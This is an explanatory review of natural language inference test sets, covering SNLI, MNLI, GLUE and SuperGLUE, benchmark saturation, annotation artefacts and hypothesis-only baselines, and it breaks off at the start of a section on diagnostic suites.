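# Adversarial and diagnostic test sets for natural language inference, compared with standard benchmarks such as GLUE

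## Natural language inference and the standard benchmarks

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels how they are related. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if the premise leaves it open. For example, given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is labeled entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is labeled contradiction, because dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is labeled neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick.

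The label records whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, regardless of whether the hypothesis is true. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) reprints a pair whose premise describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany and whose hypothesis calls him a Wimbledon champion. Becker did win Wimbledon, but the correct label is still "not entailed". "Follows" also has a looser meaning here than in logic, where one sentence entails another only if the second is true in every situation in which the first is. Early annotation guidelines told people to accept an inference that was very probable, even if not certain. Some linguists have therefore objected to the word "entailment". The task's older name, recognizing textual entailment (RTE), is still in use, and many papers use it interchangeably with natural language inference.

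Researchers adopted NLI as a test of language understanding because it requires little else. An NLI system only has to choose a label. A translation or dialogue system also has to produce fluent output and solve other hard engineering problems, so when it fails, the cause may have nothing to do with meaning. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argue in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that an NLI system must handle quantifiers, tense, pronouns, ambiguity, statements of belief and words such as "should" to choose labels well across all kinds of examples.

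### From RTE to SNLI and MNLI

The first influential series of NLI competitions, the RTE challenges, began in the mid-2000s and ran to eight rounds by 2013. The organisers wanted a common test for systems built for different tasks, so they took sentence pairs from those tasks. The first round covered seven, including question answering, machine translation and information retrieval. The pairs were realistic and carefully labelled, but each set held fewer than a thousand examples, too few to train a neural network.

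In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) set out to fix two faults in earlier datasets, their small size and the many pairs with no determinate label. Suppose the premise is that a boat sank in the Pacific, and the hypothesis is that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if they are assumed to describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they may describe different boats. Neither convention works everywhere, because assuming a single event would make a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradict one about somebody's lunch, while allowing different events would mean that almost nothing short of a universal claim could contradict anything.

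The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) tied both sentences in each pair to one scene. A crowdworker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced 570,152 pairs, nearly all with premises from Flickr30k, an existing collection of photo captions. The procedure yields equal numbers of the three labels. However, workers knew the label before they wrote each caption, and their word choices turned out to hint at it.

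For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers each chose a label without seeing the first one. A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the answer counted as correct. About 98 per cent of these pairs received a gold label, but only 58 per cent were unanimous, and agreement was lowest for the neutral label.

The photo captions in SNLI describe visible scenes in short, plain sentences and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. Within two years, the best models were a few points below human accuracy on SNLI. Williams and her co-authors therefore repeated the procedure on ten genres of American English to create the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI). The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from sources including telephone calls, government reports, travel guides, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission's report and fiction.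 Only five of the genres have training data. The "matched" half of the test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" half covers the other five.

### GLUE

By 2018 several research groups were training general-purpose language models, and they needed a way to compare them on more than one task. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, bundled nine existing English datasets into the General Language Understanding Evaluation. One task asks whether a sentence is grammatical, another whether a film review is favourable, and three ask how close two sentences or questions are in meaning. The remaining four take the form of inference:

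- MNLI, with 393,000 training pairs, keeps its three labels.
- QNLI, with 105,000, pairs a question with a sentence from Wikipedia, and the model decides whether the sentence contains the answer.
- RTE merges four of the old challenge sets into 2,500 training pairs and folds neutral and contradiction into one label, "not entailment".
- WNLI has 634 training pairs and tests pronouns. From "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for instance, it follows that the trophy is too big, and it does not follow that the suitcase is.

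Entrants run their system on the test items and upload the answers to a website, which holds the correct labels and returns the scores. Nobody had published the test labels for four of the nine datasets. The overall score is a macro-average, the mean of the nine task scores, so a small task counts as much as a large one. WNLI has 146 test items and MNLI has about 20,000, so one more correct answer on WNLI raises the overall score as much as about 137 on MNLI. None of the first models scored above 65.1 per cent on WNLI, which is the score from always giving the more common label.

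GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. As *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observes, calling a set of tasks a "general" evaluation suggests that success on them is progress towards understanding language as a whole, and the field came to treat GLUE as a general marker of progress. GLUE also includes a small diagnostic set that sorts errors by linguistic phenomenon, but those results do not count towards the average score.

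### What a score on a standard benchmark can show

SNLI and MNLI are standard benchmarks in the sense that their training and test examples come from the same collection effort. This design works well for measuring how often a model trained on these examples will be right about new examples of the same kind. The measurement is precise because there are thousands of test items, and comparisons between models are fair because every model is tested on the same items.

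A benchmark score does not show how a model reaches its answers. Any patterns in the training data, including accidental ones, also appear in the test data, so a model that exploits these patterns can earn the same score as one that draws the inference. Average accuracy also hides failures on rare constructions. If one test item in a hundred depends on a particular construction, a model that gets every such item wrong loses only one percentage point. Williams and colleagues make this criticism of SNLI, where tense and belief come up so rarely that they barely affect results.

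NLI also lacks a natural distribution of inputs, as the GLUE paper acknowledges. For speech recognition, the natural inputs are what people say to their devices, but people don't ordinarily encounter pairs of premises and hypotheses. The instructions given to crowdworkers therefore determine the population that an NLI test set samples.

In the MNLI paper, ESIM, then among the best NLI models, scored 86.7 per cent on SNLI's test set when trained on SNLI, but 60.7 per cent when trained on MNLI, a drop of 26 points. The two datasets share the same task, the same three labels and the same way of eliciting hypotheses. The MNLI-trained model did almost equally well on genres it had seen in training and genres it had not, scoring 72.3 per cent on MNLI's matched test and 72.1 per cent on the mismatched one. Much of what ESIM had learned was therefore probably specific to its training dataset, though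 SNLI's fragmentary captions and its assumption of a shared scene must account for some of the drop. The mismatched test is a limited test of generalisation because its hypotheses come from the same pool of writers as the training data, working under nearly the same instructions.

### How fast the scores rose

When GLUE was released, its best baseline scored 70.0. Within months, Google's BERT, a model first trained on unlabelled text and then adjusted to each task, scored about 80, and by 24 May 2019 the record was 83.9. To measure how much room for improvement was left, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. The crowdworkers scored 87.1. Within weeks, Microsoft reported a higher score of 87.6 for its MT-DNN model (6 June 2019), and by early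 July the record was 88.4.

Nangia and Bowman called their human score of 87.1 conservative, and the details support them. The workers did worst relative to the machines on a task about duplicate questions, where BERT beat them by more than 12 points on one of the two measures. BERT had learned what the dataset counted as a duplicate from 364,000 examples, while the workers had 20 examples and instructions that the researchers could not get to match the labels. On MNLI the workers still led, with 92.0 per cent on the matched test against BERT's 86.7, and when Nangia and Bowman cut BERT's training data to 500 examples, its score fell to 61.8. A model that passed 87.1 was therefore better on average at reproducing the labels of nine datasets than people who had brief instructions and far fewer examples.

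By 2019, GLUE already had a successor, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues put out a public call for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and discarded those that people could not do without long training or that a BERT-based model already did well. Of the eight tasks that remained, two are NLI tasks, RTE and CommitmentBank. RTE was carried over from GLUE. CommitmentBank has only 250 training examples and requires a model to judge whether a writer is committed to the truth of an embedded clause. A strengthened BERT averaged 71.5 on the benchmark, compared with an estimated 89.8 for humans, and Wang and colleagues expected the gap to be hard to close.

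The gap between models and the human score on SuperGLUE closed in about twenty months. In October 2019, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported a score of 88.9 for Google's T5. In early January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 89.9 as a single model and 90.3 as an ensemble, and a second Google system passed the human score at about the same time. Much of the improvement came from larger scale. According to *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), T5 differed from BERT mainly in scale and was trained on 130 billion words, whereas a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. The AI Index (2021) cautioned that passing the human average does not mean outperforming people on every task. *DeBERTa* (2020) describes a milestone toward general AI but says the model does not understand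 language at a human level.

The human baseline is a weak reference point. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that on most SuperGLUE tasks the human scores are based on 100 test items, while models answer the full set. On one of these tasks, which tests reading with yes/no questions, people scored 89.0. With 100 items, that score has a standard error of about 3 points, enough to shift the eight-task average by 0.4, while DeBERTa's single-model lead over the human average was only 0.1. Where pay was recorded, human annotators earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour. Some gold labels are doubtful too. In one CommitmentBank item a speaker says of a novelist's books, "I don't think they've ever made a movie, do you?", and the label treats this as ruling out a film. By 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on GLUE and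 8th on SuperGLUE, but those rankings reflect the quality of the baseline as much as the ability of the models above it.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, including GLUE and SuperGLUE. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. It does not include human performance, because models can pass the human score and still differ measurably among themselves.

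Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high saturation. That count depends on the formula for the standard error, in which the study replaces the number of items with its square root because test sets vary so much in size. Under this formula, a test of 20,000 items with top scores near 90 per cent counts as highly saturated if the top five scores are within about 2 points of each other. With the true number of items, the limit would be 0.2 points. When the researchers used the true number, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but fewer than a fifth stayed in the same saturation band. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are highly saturated.

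Older benchmarks tended to be saturated more often, at 54.5 per cent of those over five years old compared with 42.9 per cent of those under two. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when the study considered all factors together. The other was test set size. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because of how the formula calculates saturation. Hiding the test labels made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence by itself because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. GLUE's history is consistent with it, since scores rose above the human estimate even though the server kept the answers secret.

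A saturated average can mean that the test was sound and models have mastered the task, or that they have learned patterns specific to the dataset. The average alone doesn't show which. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces a wave of deliberately difficult benchmarks to this doubt, which followed BERT's success on GLUE and the discovery that models were exploiting flaws in the data. In NLI, researchers have built three other kinds of test set alongside the standard one. The best-known adversarial collection is ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool a particular model.

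| Kind of test set | Purpose | Source of examples | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | Rank models by a single average | The same collection effort as the training data | How often the model is right on more data of the same make |
| Diagnostic suite | Locate errors by linguistic phenomenon | Pairs that carry a tag for each phenomenon involved | How well the model handles each phenomenon; the total depends on the mix |
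| Challenge set | Check for one suspected shortcut | Pairs on which that shortcut gives the wrong label | Whether the model leans on that shortcut |
| Adversarial collection | Find what current models still get wrong | People writing against a live model, with its errors kept for testing | How well a model does where the adversary model failed |

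## Annotation artefacts: labels that can be guessed without the premise

An NLI label describes a relation between two texts, so one text alone should not reveal it. In 2018 three research groups independently trained classifiers on SNLI's hypotheses without the premises, and the classifiers chose the right label for about two thirds of the test set, compared with about one third for random guessing. They did so by using patterns in the way crowdworkers had written the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) called these patterns annotation artefacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

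### Testing on hypotheses alone

To run a hypothesis-only baseline, a researcher deletes the premise from every training and test example, trains a classifier on what remains, and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. The classifier can be very simple. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf tool that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) used Naive Bayes, which multiplies the probabilities of the words under each label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used InferSent, a neural network that reads the words in order.

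| Classifier, given hypotheses only | SNLI (%) | MNLI matched (%) | MNLI mismatched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3 | – | – |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| InferSent (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

These scores overstate how many labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, because random guessing among the three labels is right a third of the time. If fastText could predict the label from the hypothesis for a share *k* of the items and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. Solving for *k* gives about 50 per cent for SNLI and 31 per cent for matched MNLI.

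Poliak and colleagues tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. The margin was widest on SNLI (35 points) and about 20 points on MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people wrote specifically for the dataset. But it was also 21 points on SPR, whose hypotheses came from templates. The classifier scored 86.6 per cent on SPR, above the best published result for models that saw the premise. Typical SPR hypotheses are that experts were sentient, which is true, and that a campaign was sentient, which is false. Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label these without a premise, so a high hypothesis-only score does not always result from careless data collection. It did on another dataset, FN+, where an automatic procedure had replaced words with supposed paraphrases and often broken the grammar, mostly in pairs labelled "not entailed".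 In small hand-checked samples, 88 per cent of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20 per cent of those it correctly labelled not entailed.

Tsuchiya compared SNLI with an older dataset, SICK, and suspects that free writing by crowdworkers caused SNLI's bias. Both datasets start from the Flickr30k photo captions and have similar vocabularies, but SICK's makers derived their sentences from the captions with hand-written rules. On SICK, Naive Bayes scored 56.7 per cent, exactly what always guessing the most common label would score. SICK has only 4,500 training pairs, though, so the classifier also had much less to learn from.

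### The words that give labels away

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ]

If the word appears under that label as often as chance predicts, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Positive values mean the two occur together more often than that. Rare words can reach extreme values by luck, so the researchers first added 100 to every count. For a word that occurs ten times, eight of them in contradictions, this lowers the contradiction share from 80 per cent to 35 per cent (108 out of 310), and the word drops off the list.

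| Label | Telltale words in SNLI | In MNLI | Probable writing habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, instrument, animal, least | some, something, various | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many | Add a detail or a purpose that the premise does not mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | never, nothing | Negate the premise, or describe something incompatible with it |

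Some of these habits may go back to SNLI's instructions, which gave workers an example about two dogs running through a field. Its entailment mentions "animals outdoors", and its neutral sentence adds "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment, and purpose clauses became a sign of neutrality. Poliak and colleagues point out that most captions describe an activity, and that a worker can contradict nearly any activity by writing that the person is asleep. In their sample, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the same for the two-word sequence "nobody is", and also finds that phrases about intention, such as "going to" and "waiting for", are signs of neutrality.

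The length of a hypothesis also hints at its label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60 per cent of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Workers apparently wrote many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8 per cent of them contain only words found in the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of neutral and contradictory hypotheses.

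These artefacts do not make any single example wrong. For instance, "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict a premise about a boy in a large pool. An artefact is a pattern across the whole dataset, so a person who checks examples one at a time will not see it.

### SNLI-Hard

Gururangan and colleagues next split each test set in two. Items that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone went into an "Easy" subset and the rest into a "Hard" one. They tested three strong models of the time, trained in the normal way with premises. On SNLI these models scored 84.7 to 86.5 per cent overall, 92.4 to 93.4 on Easy and 69.4 to 72.7 on Hard. The gap was wider on matched MNLI, where they scored 85.3 to 87.6 on Easy and 55.8 to 64.1 on Hard. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artefacts and that researchers had overestimated the field's progress.

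The gap is real, but it probably overstates how much models rely on artefacts. SNLI-Hard consists of the items that fastText misclassified from the hypothesis alone, so it still contains cues, and they tend to point to the wrong label. Items with a mistaken gold label should also be overrepresented there, because nothing in particular would lead a hypothesis-only classifier to predict the mistaken label. A model that used no artefacts might therefore do somewhat worse on SNLI-Hard than on the full test set.

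Tsuchiya made a similar split into easy and hard subsets. He then took two neural models already trained on full SNLI pairs and replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for "unknown word". The models scored 66.0 and 56.7 per cent on the easy subset and about a third on the hard subset. They had evidently learned some hypothesis cues. It is less clear whether they use those cues when given a real premise, because a premise made up only of unknown words is unlike anything in their training data.

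Gururangan and colleagues explain why trying to repair SNLI by training only on Hard items can backfire. If all the contradictions that contain "no" are removed, the word remains mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels instead. Discarding the easy items also removes inferences that a model needs to learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

### A formal definition

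PMI ranks words but sets no threshold for how strong a correlation must be to count as an artefact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a strict standard. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries any information about the label. In symbols, *p*(*y* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) is the same for every label *y*, for every feature *x<sub>i</sub>*. For NLI with three labels, the examples containing any given word should be one third entailments, one third neutral and one third contradictions. They argue that meaning depends on how words combine, so a competent reader does not decide that a sentence is a contradiction because it contains "sleeping".

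An artefact is then a statistically significant departure from that even split. If a word occurs *n* times and a share *p̂* of those occurrences carries a given label, the test statistic is

*z* = ( *p̂* − *p*₀ ) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

where *p*₀ is the expected share, one third for SNLI. Take an invented word seen 100 times, 80 of them in contradictions. The numerator is 0.80 − 0.333 = 0.467, the denominator is √(0.222/100) = 0.0471, and *z* is about 9.9. SNLI has some 28,000 distinct words, and with so many tests a few would look suspicious by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which means that a word needs a *z* of roughly 5 to count. Two more invented words show how this differs from PMI:

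| Times seen | Share in contradictions | PMI, without smoothing | *z* | Artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 0.88 | 3.1 | No |
| 100 | 80% | 0.88 | 9.9 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.08 | 5.7 | Yes |

PMI does not distinguish between the first two and gives almost no weight to the third. The *z*-test detects common words that are slightly skewed toward one label, and SNLI has a great many of these. The two strongest signs of the neutral label are "for" and "to".

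Gardner and colleagues also showed why collecting more data does not help. In their model, a writer draws examples for a two-label task from an unbiased pool. Whenever a certain word appears with the second label, the writer rejects the example with probability *r* and draws again. Among the surviving examples that contain the word, the share with the first label is 1/(2 − *r*). That is one half if *r* is 0, two thirds if *r* is 0.5, and 1 if the writer always rejects. This share does not depend on the number of examples, so as the dataset grows, the bias stays the same while the random noise that might hide it shrinks. A larger dataset made in the same way will therefore show more artefacts.

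A word's association with a label can be detectable but too small to matter. To test whether models learn the weaker associations, Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model single-word inputs, comparing the 50 words with the highest *z* for each label with the 50 lowest. The model's probability for the label was higher on the high-*z* words by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on the much smaller RTE dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the test measures which label a model favours without other evidence and may be a poor guide to its behaviour on whole sentences.

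### Objections to balancing every word

On this definition, every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) replies that these correlations differ, because a feature can carry information about the label even if changing the feature would not change the label. Such features are the worst case, because their correlations with the label often fail to carry over to new data. Hypothesis length is an example, since padding a sentence to twelve words does not change its label. Deleting "not" from "The dog is not running", however, usually does. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features that affect the label are more common in language tasks, and that a dataset need not balance them across labels.

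Balancing a dataset is also difficult in practice. According to *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), too little balancing leaves spurious correlations behind, and too much discards meaningful signal. SNLI's vocabulary of 28,000 words makes about 390 million possible word pairs, but the dataset has only 570,000 examples, so combinations of words can still favour one label even when each word is evenly split across labels. Extending the balancing to triples and eventually whole sentences would leave text that could no longer predict the label, so a model would have nothing to learn.

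These objections are weaker for an NLI test set than for many other tasks. Gardner and colleagues discuss the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are favourable, and a system that sorts reviews ought to use that fact. But NLI has no natural distribution of inputs, so there is no true rate at which "sleeping" goes with contradiction, only the rate that SNLI's workers happened to produce. Aiming for an even split of labels on common words therefore makes the test more informative with little loss of realism, even if nobody can achieve that split for every word.

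One way to remove artefacts is to edit existing examples and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues calculate, under strong simplifying assumptions, that this works when the edits change the label about half the time. If the edits always reverse the label, each cue then predicts the opposite label. They checked this on two sets of edits from an earlier paper led by Gardner. In a set of yes/no questions, edits involving the typical word changed the answer 43 per cent of the time, and nearly all the artefacts disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, the edits always reversed the label, and the artefacts were as strong as before.

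### Whether models ignore the premise

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a hypothesis-only baseline can show that a cue is present, but not that a model trained on whole examples follows it. Many readers took the hypothesis-only results to mean that models trained on SNLI don't use the premise. That doesn't follow, because the results came from a separate classifier that had no premise to use.

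Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training an NLI model to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A student who never sees the premises has to learn the giveaways, but one who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly. To test whether models trained on the full input had learned the task or the giveaways, they picked SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking an ox in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. In the new premise she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment.

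A model that follows the cue in the hypothesis gives the old label and gets the new item wrong. RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, was trained on ordinary SNLI and saw none of the edited items before the test. The table gives its accuracy on the 300 SNLI items, 50 for each direction of change.

| Original label | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
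| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

RoBERTa's average is 73 per cent, compared with 16 for the bag-of-words model. On another 300 items, from a related task about whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion, RoBERTa scored about 75. So it was using the premise most of the time, but its accuracy on unedited SNLI was 91 per cent, which means it was not always using the premise, or not well enough. The 42 per cent for neutral items turned into entailments stands out even though there were only 50 of them. Perhaps the added details and purposes that mark neutral hypotheses are harder to override than a word like "nobody", but the study does not isolate the cause. Srikanth and Rudinger treat a strong hypothesis-only score only as a warning that models might be ignoring the premise.

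Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found more mixed results in a larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. An unrelated premise should make the pair neutral, or "not entailment" where there are only two labels. Among pairs that a model had first given some other label, they measured the share for which the swap changed the model's answer, which they call attentiveness.

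Models fine-tuned on RTE had attentiveness scores between 97 and 100 per cent. On MNLI, twelve models ranged from 47 to 82 per cent, so their answers often stayed the same when the premise was replaced with an unrelated one. The strength of the hypothesis-only baseline did not reliably predict attentiveness. The baseline was weak for RTE and strong for MNLI, as expected, but on reading-comprehension datasets, models given only part of the input did very well while models given the full input were at least 95 per cent attentive. Attentiveness also depended on how a model was used. When the number of worked examples in GPT-3's prompt increased from zero to nine, its accuracy on MNLI rose from 54 to 77 per cent and its attentiveness fell from 93 to 62 per cent.

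Part of the difference between RTE and MNLI may be due to the labels. An MNLI model given an unrelated premise can treat the two sentences as descriptions of incompatible events and answer "contradiction". If it gave the same answer with the original premise, the test counts it as ignoring the premise even though it used it. This cannot happen with RTE, which has no contradiction label. Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI for a related reason. Its captions mention "a man" or "a woman" so often that two random ones can seem to describe the same person, and in a check of 50 swapped pairs, only 70 per cent were neutral. The better result for SNLI in the earlier study is therefore consistent with the worse result for MNLI in this one.

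The defect was also easy to remove by training. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs labelled neutral to the MNLI training data, one model's attentiveness rose from 71.5 to 99.7 per cent and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3 per cent. However, a model that merely counts the words shared by premise and hypothesis would also score high on attentiveness, because random pairs share few.

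### Whether a failed baseline means clean data

Dataset builders often run the hypothesis-only test in the hope that it will fail, and report a score near chance as a sign of quality. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a dataset that passes this test and is nevertheless trivial. They added one code word to each SNLI premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), so that the two together spell out the label:

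| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so the label cannot be predicted from the code in one half of the input alone. A model that sees both halves can look up the label from the pair of codes and score 100 per cent without understanding any English. As far as the code words go, the dataset would still satisfy Gardner and colleagues' definition, because that definition covers only single features.

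Real data contain weaker versions of this. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on hypotheses alone and got 70.1 per cent accuracy. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised this to 74.6 per cent. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15 per cent of the items that the hypothesis-only model had missed, which would otherwise count as "hard". For one of these items, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the added word was "camera". The classifier switched from entailment to contradiction, the correct label. Similar training examples suggest that it did so because children near cameras in SNLI are usually smiling. A person would not think the word "camera" settled the question. Whether this association is an artefact or a faint piece of world knowledge is debatable, but the item was meant to test a different inference.

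Tsuchiya's classifier, which saw only the hypotheses, performed near chance on SICK. Yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and the overlap between premise and hypothesis predicted SICK's labels well. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of weaknesses in NLI data and models, therefore warns against treating near-chance performance as proof that a dataset is free of cues.

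A low hypothesis-only score does not always show that a task requires the premise. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 21 to 29 per cent for two large models that saw only the hypotheses, below the 33.3 expected from random guessing, and concludes that the task requires reasoning over both sentences. But these are F1 scores, which fall when a model neglects a label. If they are averages over three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer gets 16.7. Scores in the twenties could therefore mean that the models fell back on one label when the premise was missing. Low hypothesis-only scores are more informative when they come from a classifier trained on the dataset's own hypotheses, although even these rule out only one kind of pattern in the data. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that such a classifier got between 41.5 and 51.0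 per cent on the three parts of ANLI.

### Data written by language models

Hypotheses written by language models can be even easier to label without the premise than those written by crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral a third of SNLI's training premises and nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 72 per cent on the human-written data and between 86 and 96 per cent on the three model-written versions.

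The models repeated themselves more than people do. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" over 10,000 times, and about a third of its contradictions mention swimming, according to the paper's word counts. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" similarly often. A Naive Bayes classifier with only ten words as features labelled more than 60 per cent of each model-written test set correctly, while on SNLI a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label.

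Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3 per cent of GPT-4's labels and 92.7 per cent of SNLI's. Checking that a dataset's labels are correct therefore does not rule out artefacts that make them very easy to guess without the premise. GPT-4's artefacts also resembled those in the human-written data. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88 per cent on GPT-4's data, higher than on SNLI itself.

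The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. SNLI had about 2,500 writers, who were told not to reuse sentences. Each request to a language model was separate, so the model had no record of its earlier outputs, which included thousands of sentences about people swimming. The study used one prompt and models from 2023, and it did not filter their output. A different procedure might give much better results. The result still matters for attempts to repair NLI data with model-written text, such as the 2025 proposal to counter SNLI's cues by adding examples from a language model, because those examples can introduce new cues.

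### Training the artefacts away

Another approach leaves the data alone and changes the training. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, first trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and then used its confidence to weight the examples for the main model. Each example's weight is roughly 1/*c*^1.5, where *c* is the probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to its favourite label. Examples with a strong cue, such as "Nobody is sleeping", therefore count for less. (In the usual product of experts, the predictions of the two models are multiplied together. This version only reweights the examples.)

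Accuracy on SNLI barely changed, from 89.3 per cent with standard training to 89.1 with reweighting. The main model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 to 45.0 per cent, which Mathew interprets as less reliance on artefacts. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the latter is right, but the paper gives two figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 57.7 per cent in the text and 45.8 in the results table. The higher figure is incompatible with the agreement scores, because models that are right on 57.7 and 89.1 per cent of the items must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8 per cent. If the lower figure is correct, the reweighted model agrees about as often as a perfect one would, which is encouraging. But a hypothesis-only model with 45.8 per cent accuracy has missed most of the cues that fastText learned in 2018,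 and reweighting can only discount cues that the hypothesis-only model has learned.

The other evidence is thin. The paper labels its comparison of different weighting strengths as simulated. On 150 test items chosen for negation and shared words, the reweighted model scored 82.7 per cent and the standard model scored 78.9, a difference of about six items.

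## Diagnostic suites organised by linguistic phenomenon

Each example in a diagnostic suite is tagged with the linguistic phenomena it depends on, such as negation or pronouns, so researchers can score a model on each phenomenon separately. An average score, even on a test set free of artefacts, does not show which inferences a model gets wrong.

The idea of a diagnostic suite is older than neural language models. Poliak describes how Oepen and Netter distinguished test corpora from test suites in 1995. A test corpus is a sample of ordinary text, so common constructions dominate it. Test suite writers choose every item, so they can cover rare constructions systematically and include inferences that do not hold. Oepen and Netter thought researchers should use both.

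### FraCaS

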